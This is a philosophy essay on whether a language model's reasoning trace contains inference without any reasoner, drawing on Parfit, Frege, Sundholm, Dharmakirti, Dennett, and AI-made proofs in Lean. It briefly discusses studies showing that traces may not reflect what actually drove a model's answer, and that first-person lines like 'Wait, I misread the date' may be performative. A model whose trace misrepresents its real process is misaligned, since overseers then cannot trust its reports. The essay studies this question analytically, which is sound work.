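All three sentences came from one model. If a common owner were enough to join premises, the model would have joined these. People can fail in the same way. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy have sometimes cut the connections between the two halves of a patient's brain. Parfit describes a simplified version of what happens in tests. The patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right, and is asked how many colors they can see. With each hand, the patient writes "Only one." Asked which color, they write "Red" with one hand and "Blue" with the other. On the most straightforward description, a single person sees both colors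 but doesn't conclude that there are two, because the two experiences occur in separate streams. We can't explain what unites the experiences *within* a stream by saying that they belong to this patient, since the experiences in the other stream do too.

If all three sentences are instead in a single trace, both premises are in the input when the model produces "So", and the computation can draw on them together. The model is the same as before, and there is no new owner.

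Shared context makes the inference possible but doesn't guarantee it. The maze models that learned from swapped traces had a whole search in their context and found the path without it. The conclusion also has to depend on the premises, and it has to depend on them *jointly*. Suppose a researcher removes one premise or both and records how likely the model is to write the conclusion. Here are two invented patterns:

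| Premises in the trace | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
| Rule only | 50% | 10% |
| Report only | 50% | 10% |
| Both | 95% | 95% |

The effect of having the premises together, beyond their separate effects, is:

J = p(both) − p(rule only) − p(report only) + p(neither)

In the first pattern, J = 0.95 − 0.50 − 0.50 + 0.05 = 0. Each premise raises the probability of the conclusion by 0.45 whether or not the other is present, as two unrelated cues might. In the second, J = 0.95 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.80. Each premise alone raises the probability by only 0.05, and nearly all of the effect comes from the combination. We would expect the second pattern if the process had put the rule and the report together, but it doesn't prove inference, because an AND-gate also responds only to a combination.

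### An inference passed from one thinker to another

Something can draw a conclusion from premises that something else produced. Someone could copy the sentences from the first two traces into the third conversation, and the model could then conclude that the parcel was not sent on Monday. In a human case, we would say that the clerk knew the rule, the customer noticed the empty doormat, and a third person who heard from both made the inference.

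In a stranger example of Parfit's, a machine on Earth scans him and another on Mars builds an exact replica. Just before the scan, Parfit thinks, "Snow is falling." Some minutes later, the replica wakes up on Mars with an apparent memory of having just had that thought, and thinks, "So it must be cold." To the replica, this feels like one thinker having two thoughts in a row, but Parfit had the first and the replica had the second. Parfit took the case to show that we can't tell from our experience alone whether a single thinker has persisted through a train of thought.

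We can say that the replica made the whole inference, using a premise it remembered, or that the inference began in one person and ended in another. Either way, the step from snow to cold did not require one thinker to last from the premise to the conclusion, because the premise was available when the conclusion came.

The same handover can occur in a trace. Suppose one computer writes the first two sentences about the parcel, and a second computer, running a copy of the model, receives the text and writes "So it was not sent on Monday." The text contains everything the second copy needs, although that copy must recompute the activations. If the three sentences would amount to an inference when one machine writes them all, it would be odd to deny that they do when two machines share the writing.

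Copying can also split a trace. Bogdan and colleagues had a model continue from the same point 100 times. If the text up to that point contained both parcel premises, all 100 continuations could draw the conclusion. Did one reasoner become 100, or were there 100 from the start? Parfit imagines beings who constantly divide and merge, so irregularly that there would be only two non-arbitrary ways to count subjects. We could assign every moment of consciousness to its own momentary subject, or assign them all to a single World Soul. He thinks neither would be useful. Traces aren't that chaotic, but an impersonal description is clearly more convenient for the 100 continuations. We can say that the conclusion in each one depended on the same two premises, without counting reasoners.

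### Is whatever joins the premises already a subject?

An argument by Sydney Shoemaker, whose view Parfit discusses at length, would rule out inference without a subject. Shoemaker holds that a state counts as a thought only because of its role in a larger system of mental states that depends on some lasting body. The thought that the parcel did not arrive, for example, has to be connected to beliefs about parcels and time. On his view, such a system is a thinker, so if the parcel trace involved any thoughts, it also involved a thinker.

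A thinker of this kind need not exist separately from its thoughts. Parfit compares thoughts to moves in chess. A move requires a game, but the game is made up of its moves. Likewise, thoughts might require a thinker even though the thinker partly consists of them. Hume's failure to find a self apart from his perceptions would then be unsurprising, since those perceptions would be part of the self.

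Parfit suggests a reply for defenders of subjectless thought. Our concept of a thinker may require something more than the occurrence of a thought, and perhaps a thought could occur without that further thing. For example, we usually think of a thinker as something that lasts, and the process that joined the two parcel premises might be over in seconds. But Parfit is inclined to count even a replica who dies after a single thought as a subject, so a short life doesn't seem to prevent something from being a thinker.

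Much of this disagreement is about how much the word "subject" should cover. If a *minimal subject* is just whatever joins thoughts so that one can follow from others, then all inference involves a minimal subject, and the subjectless-inference version is false by definition. If a subject must also be conscious, last for some time or be responsible for its conclusions, then Williams's and Uddyotakara's arguments don't show that inference needs one, because they show at most that premises have to come together somewhere.

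The eliminative argument's premises were that inference needs a subject who infers and that there is no such subject in or behind a trace. Their plausibility depends on what counts as a subject. If a minimal subject is enough, the first premise is easy to accept, but the second is doubtful for any trace whose conclusion depends jointly on its premises. If a subject must be something more demanding, the second premise becomes more plausible, but the first needs separate support, such as Boghossian's argument from responsibility. A defender of the eliminative version can't use the minimal sense in the first premise and the demanding sense in the second.

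The debate somewhat favors defenders of the subjectless-inference version. They can cite split-brain patients and the three separate traces to show that ownership doesn't join premises, and the handover between computers to show that premises can be joined without one lasting owner. They can also describe what joins premises in terms of context and causal dependence, which researchers can test.

They still have to explain why the process that does the joining isn't itself a reasoner, if only a brief one. If they say it lacks something, such as consciousness or a lasting identity, they have to explain why a reasoner needs that and an inference doesn't. They also have to say what kind of dependence is required, since joint dependence isn't enough.

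The human cases differ from the parcel trace in another way. Lichtenberg, Hume, Vasubandhu and Parfit all assumed that there were thoughts and asked whether those thoughts needed an owner. Critics such as Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a trace involves any thoughts about parcels. A defender of subjectless inference therefore has to show that the trace involved thoughts before applying the conclusion that thoughts might not need an owner.

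Finally, traces are full of the word "I". Suppose the model writes, "Wait, I misread the date." If Cassam is right, we can't fully describe a first-person thought without saying whom it is about. A defender could say that this "I" refers to no one, but then the sentence can't be true, even if there was a misreading and correcting it led to the right answer. Or they could read the sentence as Parfit's imagined beings would, as short for "This included a misreading of the date", where "this" refers to the sequence of events that produced the trace. The sentence could then be true, but the "I" would refer to something, much as Vasubandhu's "self" refers to a stream.

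## Is the inference in the text, or in whoever reads it?

Even if no one behind the parcel trace drew its conclusion, the inference might still be in the text, where anyone can examine the argument. Or it could take place in the customer who reads the trace and becomes convinced that the parcel was not sent on Monday. Either answer would fit the no-reasoner view, because it would explain why traces seem full of reasoning without assuming that a reasoner wrote them.

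### Thoughts that need no owner

In a 1918 essay, Gottlob Frege distinguished thoughts from ideas. An *idea*, in his sense, is something in a particular person's mind, such as a sensation or a mood. It must have exactly one owner, so nobody else can have your headache. A *thought* is what a sentence expresses. Two students who learn the Pythagorean theorem have different ideas of triangles but grasp the same thought, which was true before anyone grasped it. Frege concluded that thoughts belong to a "third realm", which is neither physical nor mental. *The Extremely Special Third Realm*, a post on the blog Whereof One Can Speak, quotes his remark that thoughts "need no bearer".

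This only seems to conflict with the view, which philosophers also trace to Frege, that there are no free-floating thoughts. That view is about episodes of thinking. A student's thinking about the theorem on Tuesday afternoon needs a student, even though the theorem itself doesn't.

The thoughts the parcel trace expresses have no owner in this sense, and neither does the fact that its conclusion follows. But this was already true before the model wrote a word. Nothing happens in the third realm, so no one can draw a conclusion there. The third realm also doesn't explain how people come to know what is in it. Burge points out in *Frege on Knowing the Third Realm* that Frege wanted to explain the nature of our knowledge of arithmetic but wrote very little about how we know its foundations.

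Karl Popper went further than Frege in a 1967 lecture, "Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject", arguing that knowledge can exist without anyone who knows it. He counted the theories and arguments in books as "objective knowledge". People make them, but they don't depend on people afterwards, just as a wasps' nest is still a wasps' nest when the wasps have gone. In one of his examples, a computer calculates and prints books of logarithms, which go to libraries where nobody ever looks at most of the figures. Popper thought each figure was still objective knowledge, because somebody could in principle read and understand it.

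By that standard, a correct trace that sits unread on a company's server contains knowledge too. This is about the best argument anyone has made for locating reasoning in a text. But in Popper's example, the figures are in the books because a computer calculated them. We can agree that the books contain knowledge and still ask what the computer was doing when it calculated the figures.

### Recipes and dirty pans

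Sundholm (1998), in *Inference versus Consequence*, complains that logic textbooks confuse inference with consequence. They typically call an inference valid if its conclusion is true whenever all its premises are true, but Sundholm objects that this defines consequence. An inference is an act in which someone moves from judgments they have already made to a new one. Medieval logicians used a single term for "if A, then B", "B follows from A", "B because A" and "A, therefore B", though only the last expresses an inference.

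The textbook definition also allows an inference to be valid "blindly", a word Sundholm takes from the philosopher Franz Brentano. Someone who knows nothing about the finances of Dutch politicians might correctly guess the size of a former prime minister's fortune. Similarly, suppose a customer believes both parcel premises but picks a conclusion by drawing a slip of paper from a hat, and the slip reads "not sent on Monday". The conclusion follows from the premises, so the inference is valid by the textbook definition, but the customer has no more right to the conclusion than the guesser has to the guess.

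Sundholm requires more. A person has a right to the conclusion only if they have a chain of steps from the premises to the conclusion, each evident in itself, and have actually gone through it. If such a chain exists but nobody has gone through it, the inference is only *potentially* valid.

Sundholm also uses the word "trace", which he learned from the logician Per Martin-Löf, for what an act leaves behind. His example is making a Béarnaise sauce. The cook leaves dirty pans and spots of butter, but there is also the recipe, which is a plan of the same act that others can follow. A mathematician who proves a theorem likewise leaves coffee cups and chalk marks, along with a written proof.

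A reader can follow the parcel trace from the premises to the conclusion, regardless of what produced it. But this doesn't show that an inference took place when the trace was written, just as a recipe doesn't show that anyone has ever made the dish. Treating the trace as a sign that an inference took place requires evidence about how it was produced.

A written argument can therefore be valid even though no one has drawn its conclusion. A simple program could take sentences from old newspapers, put them into the form "If P, then Q; not Q; so not P", and print a million valid arguments. Most would combine events that nobody had ever considered together.

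### What a proof checker verifies

Proof checkers make this separation unusually clear. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small program at its core, the *kernel*, accepts a theorem only if every step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results. In Lean, the parcel argument could look like this:

```
theorem parcel (P Q : Prop) (rule : P → Q) (report : ¬Q) : ¬P :=
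  fun sent => report (rule sent)
```

Here P stands for "the parcel was sent on Monday" and Q for "it arrived by Thursday". The first line gives the two premises, named "rule" and "report", and the conclusion, ¬P ("not P"). The second line is the proof. "Rule" turns any proof that the parcel was sent on Monday into a proof that it arrived by Thursday, which "report" contradicts. The kernel would reject any attempt to prove P from "rule" and Q instead.

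The kernel accepts these two lines whether a logician typed them, a student copied them or a random program happened to produce them. It checks that the conclusion is a logical consequence of the premises, and passing that check doesn't show who, if anyone, inferred it.

It can also accept proofs that nobody could read. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed the first proof in the 1990s. In August 2026, a team of AI agents began writing a version in Lean, and finished in a little under two weeks. Anthropic reports that the agents produced about six billion tokens. The result contains 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's day-by-day account. At 250 words a minute, and three words for every four tokens, someone reading day and night would need about 34 years to read everything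 the agents wrote.

People had inferred Fermat's theorem long before, but many of the intermediate theorems are probably conclusions that no person has ever drawn in this form. Each follows from a chain of steps that nobody has gone through, unless the agents did.

The kernel goes through every step too. But Sundholm requires the steps to be evident to the one who takes them, and it would be strange to suppose that anything about Fermat's theorem becomes evident to a program that matches expressions against rules. The kernel's approval is also an event in a computer, which is different from one proposition following from others, and the first can occur without the second. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept a short, bogus proof of the theorem.

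### The paper signed by Claude

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper signed "Claude, Anthropic" that solved the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades.

The problem is about operators, which turn one vector into another. Take infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes add up to a finite total. These lists form a space called ℓ², the standard example of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. One operator on it shifts every entry one place to the right and puts a zero in front:

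(a, b, c, …) → (0, a, b, …)

The operator turns a list that begins with zero into another list that begins with zero, so these lists form an *invariant subspace*, one that the operator never takes you out of. The problem was whether every operator on such a space has an invariant subspace other than the whole space and the one that contains only the zero vector. The operator must be linear and bounded (there is a limit to how much it stretches vectors). The subspace must be closed (it includes the limits of its own sequences).

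Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator on ℓ² with no such subspace. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that the operator is the limit of a sequence of simpler ones. These extend operators that act on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces and send every vector to zero if applied enough times. The proof then assumes that the final operator has an invariant subspace and derives a contradiction.

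Frege might have objected to that last step. He held that nothing can be inferred from false premises, or from a mere hypothesis, and the assumption that there is an invariant subspace is both. Sundholm suggests reconciling this with ordinary proofs by reading each line as a judgment of the form "C is true, provided that A is true", which one can know without believing A. Whoever goes through the proof is then making inferences all along, even though the assumption is false.

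The paper came with a version in Lean. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the auditors rebuilt it from source and ran it through three separate proof checkers, which all accepted it. The proof depends on 55,855 definitions and results and on no axioms besides Lean's three standard ones.

The auditors also deleted the word "closed" from the theorem, and the proof failed, as it should have, because the theorem is false without that word. If one starts from a nonzero vector and repeatedly applies any operator on this space, the finite linear combinations of that vector and the results form an invariant subspace that is never the whole space.

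No checker can establish that the theorem in Lean is the one mathematicians had in mind. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that Anthropic acknowledges this in its own files and lists some differences between the paper and the Lean proof. For instance, the two use different kinds of limit to define the operator, and one estimate in Lean has an extra factor of two. Somebody has to read the formal statement and understand it. The auditors did so, tracing each term back to its definition, and found that the statement expresses the problem about Hilbert spaces.

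In January 2013, the mathematicians Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof of the opposite answer, that every such operator has an invariant subspace. Within days, someone found a gap in the argument, and they withdrew the proof. Their conclusion didn't follow, and we now know it was false, but nobody doubts that they inferred it. The conclusion of Claude's paper certainly follows, and the dispute is about whether anyone inferred it before people read the proof.

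### How the proof came about

According to a note at the end of the paper, an internal research model found the proof on November 14. Anthropic's researchers then read the argument, confirmed it and worked with Claude to improve the writing. On November 5, while working on the problem, Claude had read a construction from a result that OpenAI published in October, and the note acknowledges this debt.

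OpenAI's result was about *hyperinvariant* subspaces, which are invariant under every operator that commutes with the original one (applying the two in either order gives the same result). An operator can lack hyperinvariant subspaces and still have ordinary invariant ones, so OpenAI's goal was more modest.

Both constructions are made of blocks that have to be kept apart. OpenAI separated them with projections that commute with the operator. A projection, P, maps the whole space onto a subspace and leaves the vectors in that subspace unchanged. If P commutes with the operator T, then for any vector x in the subspace:

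P(Tx) = T(Px) = Tx

So P leaves Tx unchanged. Tx is therefore in the subspace too, so the subspace is invariant under T. OpenAI's method of separation thus produces an invariant subspace, which Claude's operator had to avoid. Claude's construction instead couples copies of the same block through small perturbations.

Defenders of the no-reasoner view can easily explain why the proof is valid. Its conclusion follows from the axioms whether or not anyone reasons from them. But this doesn't explain why a model discovered the proof in November 2026, because the conclusion also followed from the axioms during the decades when nobody could find a proof.

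The model is very unlikely to have found the proof by generating candidates at random until one passed. Suppose, for illustration, that a proof takes 200 steps and that each step has 1,000 plausible continuations, only one of which is useful. A program that guessed whole proofs would succeed about once in 10⁶⁰⁰ attempts. With feedback after each guess on whether the step was useful, it would need only about 100,000 guesses. But a proof checker reports only whether a step is valid, and most valid steps don't help complete the proof. Something in the process that produced the proof must have favored steps that were useful as well as valid.

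Retrieval can explain part of this, since the model had read OpenAI's construction. But the model had to change how the blocks were separated, and the replacement couldn't have come from that construction.

Someone who holds the eliminative version can reply that whatever favored the useful steps was not inference, because no one was inferring. That is consistent, but the process that explains the proof was still sensitive to what follows from what and to which steps would help. Denying that this process was "inference" adds nothing to our understanding of how the proof came about.

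The subjectless-inference version accounts for the case better. The work started from OpenAI's result, continued through at least nine days of a model's computation, and then went to researchers who confirmed the argument and helped rewrite it. A defender can describe how each part depended on earlier ones without deciding whose inference it was. But someone who thinks the model is a reasoner can give the same history and add that mathematicians also borrow constructions and modify them. The dates and the acknowledgment don't show how the model arrived at the coupled blocks, so they can't settle which view is right.

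The model may have been unable to authorize others to assert its conclusion. In the outline of a later talk, *“Inference versus Consequence” revisited revisited*, Sundholm suggests that someone who says "therefore" gives others permission to assert the conclusion on the speaker's authority, provided that they have authority for the premises. Cowen and Gallardo gave that permission, but when the gap appeared they withdrew it and promised not to announce anything further until other specialists had reviewed it. Readers of Claude's paper can rely on the researchers who confirmed the argument and on the proof checkers, but it is doubtful whether the model's signature gives them any further authority. That supports Boghossian's view that machines can't be responsible for their conclusions, but it doesn't show that the model drew no conclusions.

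### A poem washed up by the waves

Text with no author is an old puzzle in literary theory. In a 1982 essay, the critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels ask you to imagine finding squiggles in the sand on a beach that spell the first stanza of a Wordsworth poem. You might understand the words without asking where they came from. Then a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza beneath the first.

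You now have to decide whether an author is somehow responsible, such as the ghost of Wordsworth or a living sea, or whether the marks are an accident of erosion. If they are an accident, Knapp and Michaels argue, they only resemble words. They add that you would change your mind again if a submarine surfaced and scientists climbed out, shouting that their experiment had worked. Knapp and Michaels hold that there is no language without intention, so that whether computers can speak depends entirely on whether they can have intentions. This is close to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument that a model's outputs mean nothing.

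Suppose the waves write the parcel argument in the sand instead. Someone waiting for a parcel walks by, recognizes the delivery rule, remembers the empty doormat and concludes that the parcel was not sent on Monday. The walker has certainly made an inference, and neither the waves nor the sand has. This is the best case for the proposal that the inference is in the reader, and people who hold the no-reasoner view could say that a trace is like the writing in the sand, only more reliable.

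But the sentences of a trace can depend on each other in a way that the marks in the sand don't. If the walker rubs out the second sentence and writes "It arrived on Wednesday" before the next wave comes in, the change can affect what the walker concludes, but not what the wave leaves behind. When researchers change a sentence in a trace, the model often continues differently and sometimes reaches a different answer.

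### Libraries and new names

Libraries may be a better comparison than waves, because the text in a library has authors. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has described language models as a "cultural technology", like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written but have no ideas of their own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view *bibliotechnism* and examine how far one can defend it.

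When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence has what Lederman and Mahowald call basic meaning, which only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. Every printed copy, and even an accidental photocopy, has only derived meaning.

Language models usually write new sentences instead of copying existing ones. Lederman and Mahowald start with a simpler program that replaces each name in a sentence with a random one. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". Perhaps no one has ever thought this, but it means something, because the words and the way they fit together come from people. A program that drew single words at random might occasionally print a perfect sentence too. Lederman and Mahowald think its words would have meaning, but the sentence as a whole would not, any more than a sentence the wind had blown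 into a sand dune would.

On their account, the difference depends on whether the program is sensitive to the right features of the text it learned from, which for a language model means the text's intelligibility.

Could inferences be derived in the same way? A photocopied proof records an inference its author once made, so one could call the copied text a derived inference. The parcel trace might qualify too, since people have drawn thousands of conclusions of the same form. Claude's paper is harder to classify this way because, although people had used each of its general methods of proof, nobody had ever reached its conclusion by that route, as far as anyone knows. Intelligibility isn't enough either, because Cowen and Gallardo's argument was intelligible but its conclusion didn't follow.

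Another problem with the library comparison, according to Lederman and Mahowald, is that models can introduce new names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and list true facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But presumably nobody had ever used it for him, so the name can't have inherited that reference from the training data.

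Lederman and Mahowald describe a second example, which they did not run. A model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then discusses them. Nobody could have referred to those parts before, because the picture didn't exist.

If these names refer to anything, a defender of the library comparison has to find a human intention that makes them do so. Lederman and Mahowald consider several candidates:

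- **The people who rated the model's replies during training.** But a model without that training could probably do the task as well.
- **The developers.** A thermometer may display a temperature that no one has ever thought about, and its maker's general intention explains why the number stands for a temperature. However, one team could build a model as a chatbot and another could build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if the name referred in one case and not in the other.
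- **The user who wrote the prompt.** But if a random program had happened to produce the same prompt, "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising answer. Their worry is that a reader can understand words in the sand just as well as words on a page, so a theory based on the reader has trouble explaining why only the words on the page mean anything.

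Lederman and Mahowald think it is simpler to suppose that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behavior well. We explain why someone buys coffee by saying that they want it, not by describing their cells. But saying that a falling apple wants to reach the ground adds nothing to what gravity already explains. They conclude that new names are some evidence that models have intentions, at least for anyone who gives interpretationism some credence.

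Claude's paper is about an operator that nobody had described before, which mathematicians can now call T and prove things about. A defender of the library comparison has an easier reply here, because a definition fixes what T is, and the words in the definition could have derived meaning. "Marion Starlight" had no definition, though the facts that GPT-4 listed might fix what the name refers to in the same way. The reply helps less with inference, because a definition of T doesn't explain how the model found an operator with the right properties.

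### Inference for others

The Indian Buddhist logicians Dignaga, who worked around 500 CE, and Dharmakirti, who developed his ideas a century or so later, distinguished *inference for oneself* from *inference for others*. Someone who sees smoke on a hill and realizes that there must be a fire has made an inference for oneself, which is a mental event. An inference for others is an argument stated to another person, such as "Where there is smoke there is fire, as in a kitchen, and there is smoke on that hill." Dharmakirti thought the speaker didn't need to add that there was a fire on the hill, because the hearer would work that out.

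Dharmakirti held that we call a statement an inference only loosely, because it causes an inference in the hearer. We give the cause the name of its effect, just as Sanskrit writers say that ghee *is* long life because they think eating it makes people live longer.

This explains how a trace could deserve to be called reasoning even if no one reasoned in writing it. The customer reads about the delivery rule and the missing parcel and draws the conclusion. The text is then called reasoning because the customer reasoned while reading it.

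However, the theory fits authorless text less well than it seems to. Dignaga defined an inference for others as making known what one has recognized *oneself*. The speaker on the hillside has already inferred that there is a fire and is helping someone else to infer it. If no one had made the first inference, the words might still have the same effect on the hearer, but they wouldn't fit the definition.

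The hearer also has to reason from the premises. If a customer skips to the last line and believes it, they accept the conclusion on trust instead of inferring it from the rule and the empty doormat. And when users see only a summary of the trace, the summary causes any inference they make.

### Do readers follow the same path as the model?

If readers do the reasoning, they may be following a different path from the one that produced the text. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influenced a later one.

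They began with traces that DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3 had written for 15 easy arithmetic problems. To find the real dependencies, they removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the later sentence again:

s<sub>c</sub> → s<sub>t</sub> if and only if M(q, s<sub>1</sub> … s<sub>t−1</sub>) ≉ M(q, s<sub>1</sub> … s<sub>t−1</sub> without s<sub>c</sub>)

Here q is the problem, s<sub>t</sub> is the later sentence, s<sub>c</sub> is the one the researchers removed, M gives the model's next sentence, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The model always output its most probable token, so chance couldn't cause a difference. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or below as a change and 8 or above as no change, and left out the rest.

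Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. They saw a trace up to a certain sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. They also saw how that sentence would have begun without the correct earlier sentence. Participants averaged 29% correct, and the best score was 48%. Guessing would give 25%. Participants did no better if they took longer, had a scientific background or often used AI.

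Agreement between readers was not a strong sign that they were right, either. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same answer, but these popular answers were right only 40% of the time. Participants got 37.8% of the questions right on R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, the latter being worse than guessing. Everyone answered the same 50 questions, so these figures depend a good deal on which questions the researchers included.

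In one problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The reader has to choose the earlier sentence in the trace that explains why the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model would have gone on to write about what to find first. Many readers would probably choose a sentence that repeats the details of the problem, including the length of a sprint.

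In one sense, a reader who chose the sentence with the details would be right, because it supports the claim that each sprint is 60 meters. Removing it changed nothing, presumably because the model could still find the length in the problem. Levy and colleagues were measuring what caused a sentence to appear at that point, and a reader can follow an argument without knowing that. Similarly, someone reading a published proof by a human can see which lemmas support the theorem but not which conversation led the mathematician to write them down.

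The study still counts against treating a trace as a record of how the model got to its answer. It also fits part of the reader proposal, since the story people find in a trace seems to be largely their own. But readers can be wrong about the dependencies between sentences only if some exist. In these traces, some sentences had influenced later ones before any of the 80 participants saw them. Levy and colleagues describe the models as a new kind of language user, one that uses language effectively but very differently from people, and don't conclude that the models merely produce text for people to interpret.

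### Traces that no person reads

Suppose a delivery company uses a reasoning model to sort complaints. For each complaint, the model writes a trace and then one word, "Monday" or "other", which another program uses to route the case. The company deletes the traces immediately. For one complaint, the model writes the parcel trace and then "other". If the second sentence of that trace had been "It arrived on Wednesday", the model would have written "Monday".

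On the reader proposal, no inference took place, because nobody read the trace. Yet the answer depended on the written premises just as it would have if a customer had been watching. If an employee had read the trace a week later, the employee might have made an inference then, but that couldn't explain why the model had already written "other".

A defender could reserve the word "inference" for what the employee does. This is the eliminative version again, and it needs its own argument that nothing in the process amounted to inferring. Pointing out that readers make inferences isn't enough, because the employee can infer something from the trace whether or not the model did, just as a student can work through a proof that Wiles had already worked through.

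The other option is to say that the model read the trace, since it takes in all the text so far before it produces each token. If that counts as reading, and if the inference belongs to whoever reads the premises and reaches the conclusion because of them, then the model inferred that the parcel was not sent on Monday. The reader proposal would then contradict the no-reasoner view, because the model would be a reasoner.

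To avoid this, a defender has to explain why the model doesn't count as a reader. They might say that it doesn't understand the words, or that reading requires consciousness or an ability to take the premises as support for the conclusion. Each of these has already come up as a reason to deny that the model reasons, and its strength doesn't depend on the point about readers.

The six billion tokens from the Fermat project raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. The system kept a plain-language description of each theorem to help the agents find and reuse results. These descriptions are much like Dharmakirti's inferences for others, since an agent that read one could then prove something that depended on it. But most of the descriptions had no readers except other agents.

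## If something does reason, what is it, and does the no-reasoner view prove too much?

No one reads the traces of the delivery company's sorting model, but an employee could still predict its decisions by supposing that it knows the delivery rule, believes what the customer wrote and draws the conclusion that follows. Some philosophers hold that if suppositions like these predict the model's decisions well enough, it needs nothing more to be a reasoner.

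### Predicting a system by treating it as a reasoner

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this idea in a 1971 paper, using chess computers as an example. Predicting a good chess program's next move from the physics of the computer's circuits or the details of the program would take far too long. It's much easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and will pick a good move. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*, and later argued that anything whose behavior we can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs. This is a form of interpretationism, the view behind Lederman and Mahowald's argument about invented names.

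Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, argued that to work out what someone's words mean, we have to assume that they are right about most things. Otherwise we couldn't tell a false belief from a word we had misunderstood. Brandom (2016) explains in *Panoramas of Mind and Meaning* that Davidson thought we could make sense of particular errors only against a background of mostly true beliefs. Language models do fairly well by this standard, because much of what they write about everyday matters is true.

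Models do less well on consistency. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein say the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough that goals best explain them. They find the way models play games suggestive but not decisive. If rewording a complaint changed the sorting model's answer from "other" to "Monday", the employee would do better to study the wording than to ask what the model believes.

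A defender of the no-reasoner view can also object when the predictions succeed. Readers can often predict what Sherlock Holmes will do next by supposing that he reasons, even though he doesn't exist. Dennett's supporters could answer that these predictions work because Arthur Conan Doyle reasoned when he wrote the stories. But then a successful prediction shows at most that there is a reasoner somewhere, without identifying it.

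For Dennett, once we know how well the intentional stance predicts a system, there is no further fact about whether it "really" reasons. Anyone who objects that reasoning requires something the sorting model lacks has to say what that is.

### The model

Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that the reasoner is the model itself. They claim that whatever answers a question must have beliefs and intentions, and by further inferences of the same kind they conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They don't rely on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role.

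But a critic can follow the links in reverse. Someone who is sure that models have no beliefs can conclude that ChatGPT has never answered a question. So the argument depends on which claim we are more willing to give up. People say that a cash machine "wants" their PIN, but most would take that back if pressed. Far fewer would take back the claim that ChatGPT answered their question, and Cappelen and Dever argue at length that such claims are neither loose talk nor pretense. Still, people's confidence could come from how convincing the text is, and a defender of the no-reasoner view can accept that the text is convincing.

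Goldstein and Levinstein use existing theories of when an internal state represents something. Depending on the theory, the state must carry information about the world, affect behavior, take part in familiar patterns of reasoning, have a structure like that of the thing it represents, or result from a selection process such as evolution. They argue that models' activations satisfy all five conditions.

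Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The training data included neither the board nor the rules. The researchers trained probes to read the state of each of the board's 64 squares from the model's activations, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Millière and Buckner describe a follow-up in which researchers altered the activations to "flip" a square. The model's next move changed to fit the altered board, so the model was using the information and not merely storing it.

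Getting from a list of moves to the state of a board looks a lot like working something out. But Millière and Buckner also cite evidence that Othello-GPT uses a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict, instead of one consistent method. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have beliefs, because they think beliefs also require stable dispositions to act.

Gottlieb and colleagues doubt that such networks can keep track of what a symbol stands for, but Millière and Buckner report that a model trained on simple programs learned to follow chains of variables, such as a = 7, b = a, c = b, whatever the variables and values were. It's less clear how far this applies to models trained on ordinary text. They seem able to form a general mechanism for syllogisms, but their knowledge of the world can override it.

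A defender of the no-reasoner view can accept all these findings and say that the representations belong to processes inside the model, just as representations of edges and distances belong to early vision. This reply fits the subjectless-inference version of the view better than the eliminative version, whose defenders would again have to reserve the word "inference" for what a subject does.

### The character

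In 2023, Shanahan and two colleagues proposed that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. Their example was the game of twenty questions. A user asks the model to think of an object, and the model says it has. The user asks several yes-or-no questions and gives up, and the model names an object. If the user then regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers just as well. A person who had thought of an object would have had a particular one in mind from the start, whereas the model only had to continue playing the part of such a person.

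Similarly, "Wait, I misread the date" in a trace may be a line that suits the character, whether or not any misreading took place.

Anthropic's *persona selection model* gives the character a larger role. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as the view that a model learns to simulate many characters in its first stage of training, and that later training shapes one of them into the Assistant that users meet. This is a good reason to treat the Assistant as the reasoner. The same network could write as an anxious clerk or a brisk detective, so a stable outlook belongs more naturally to the Assistant than to the network.

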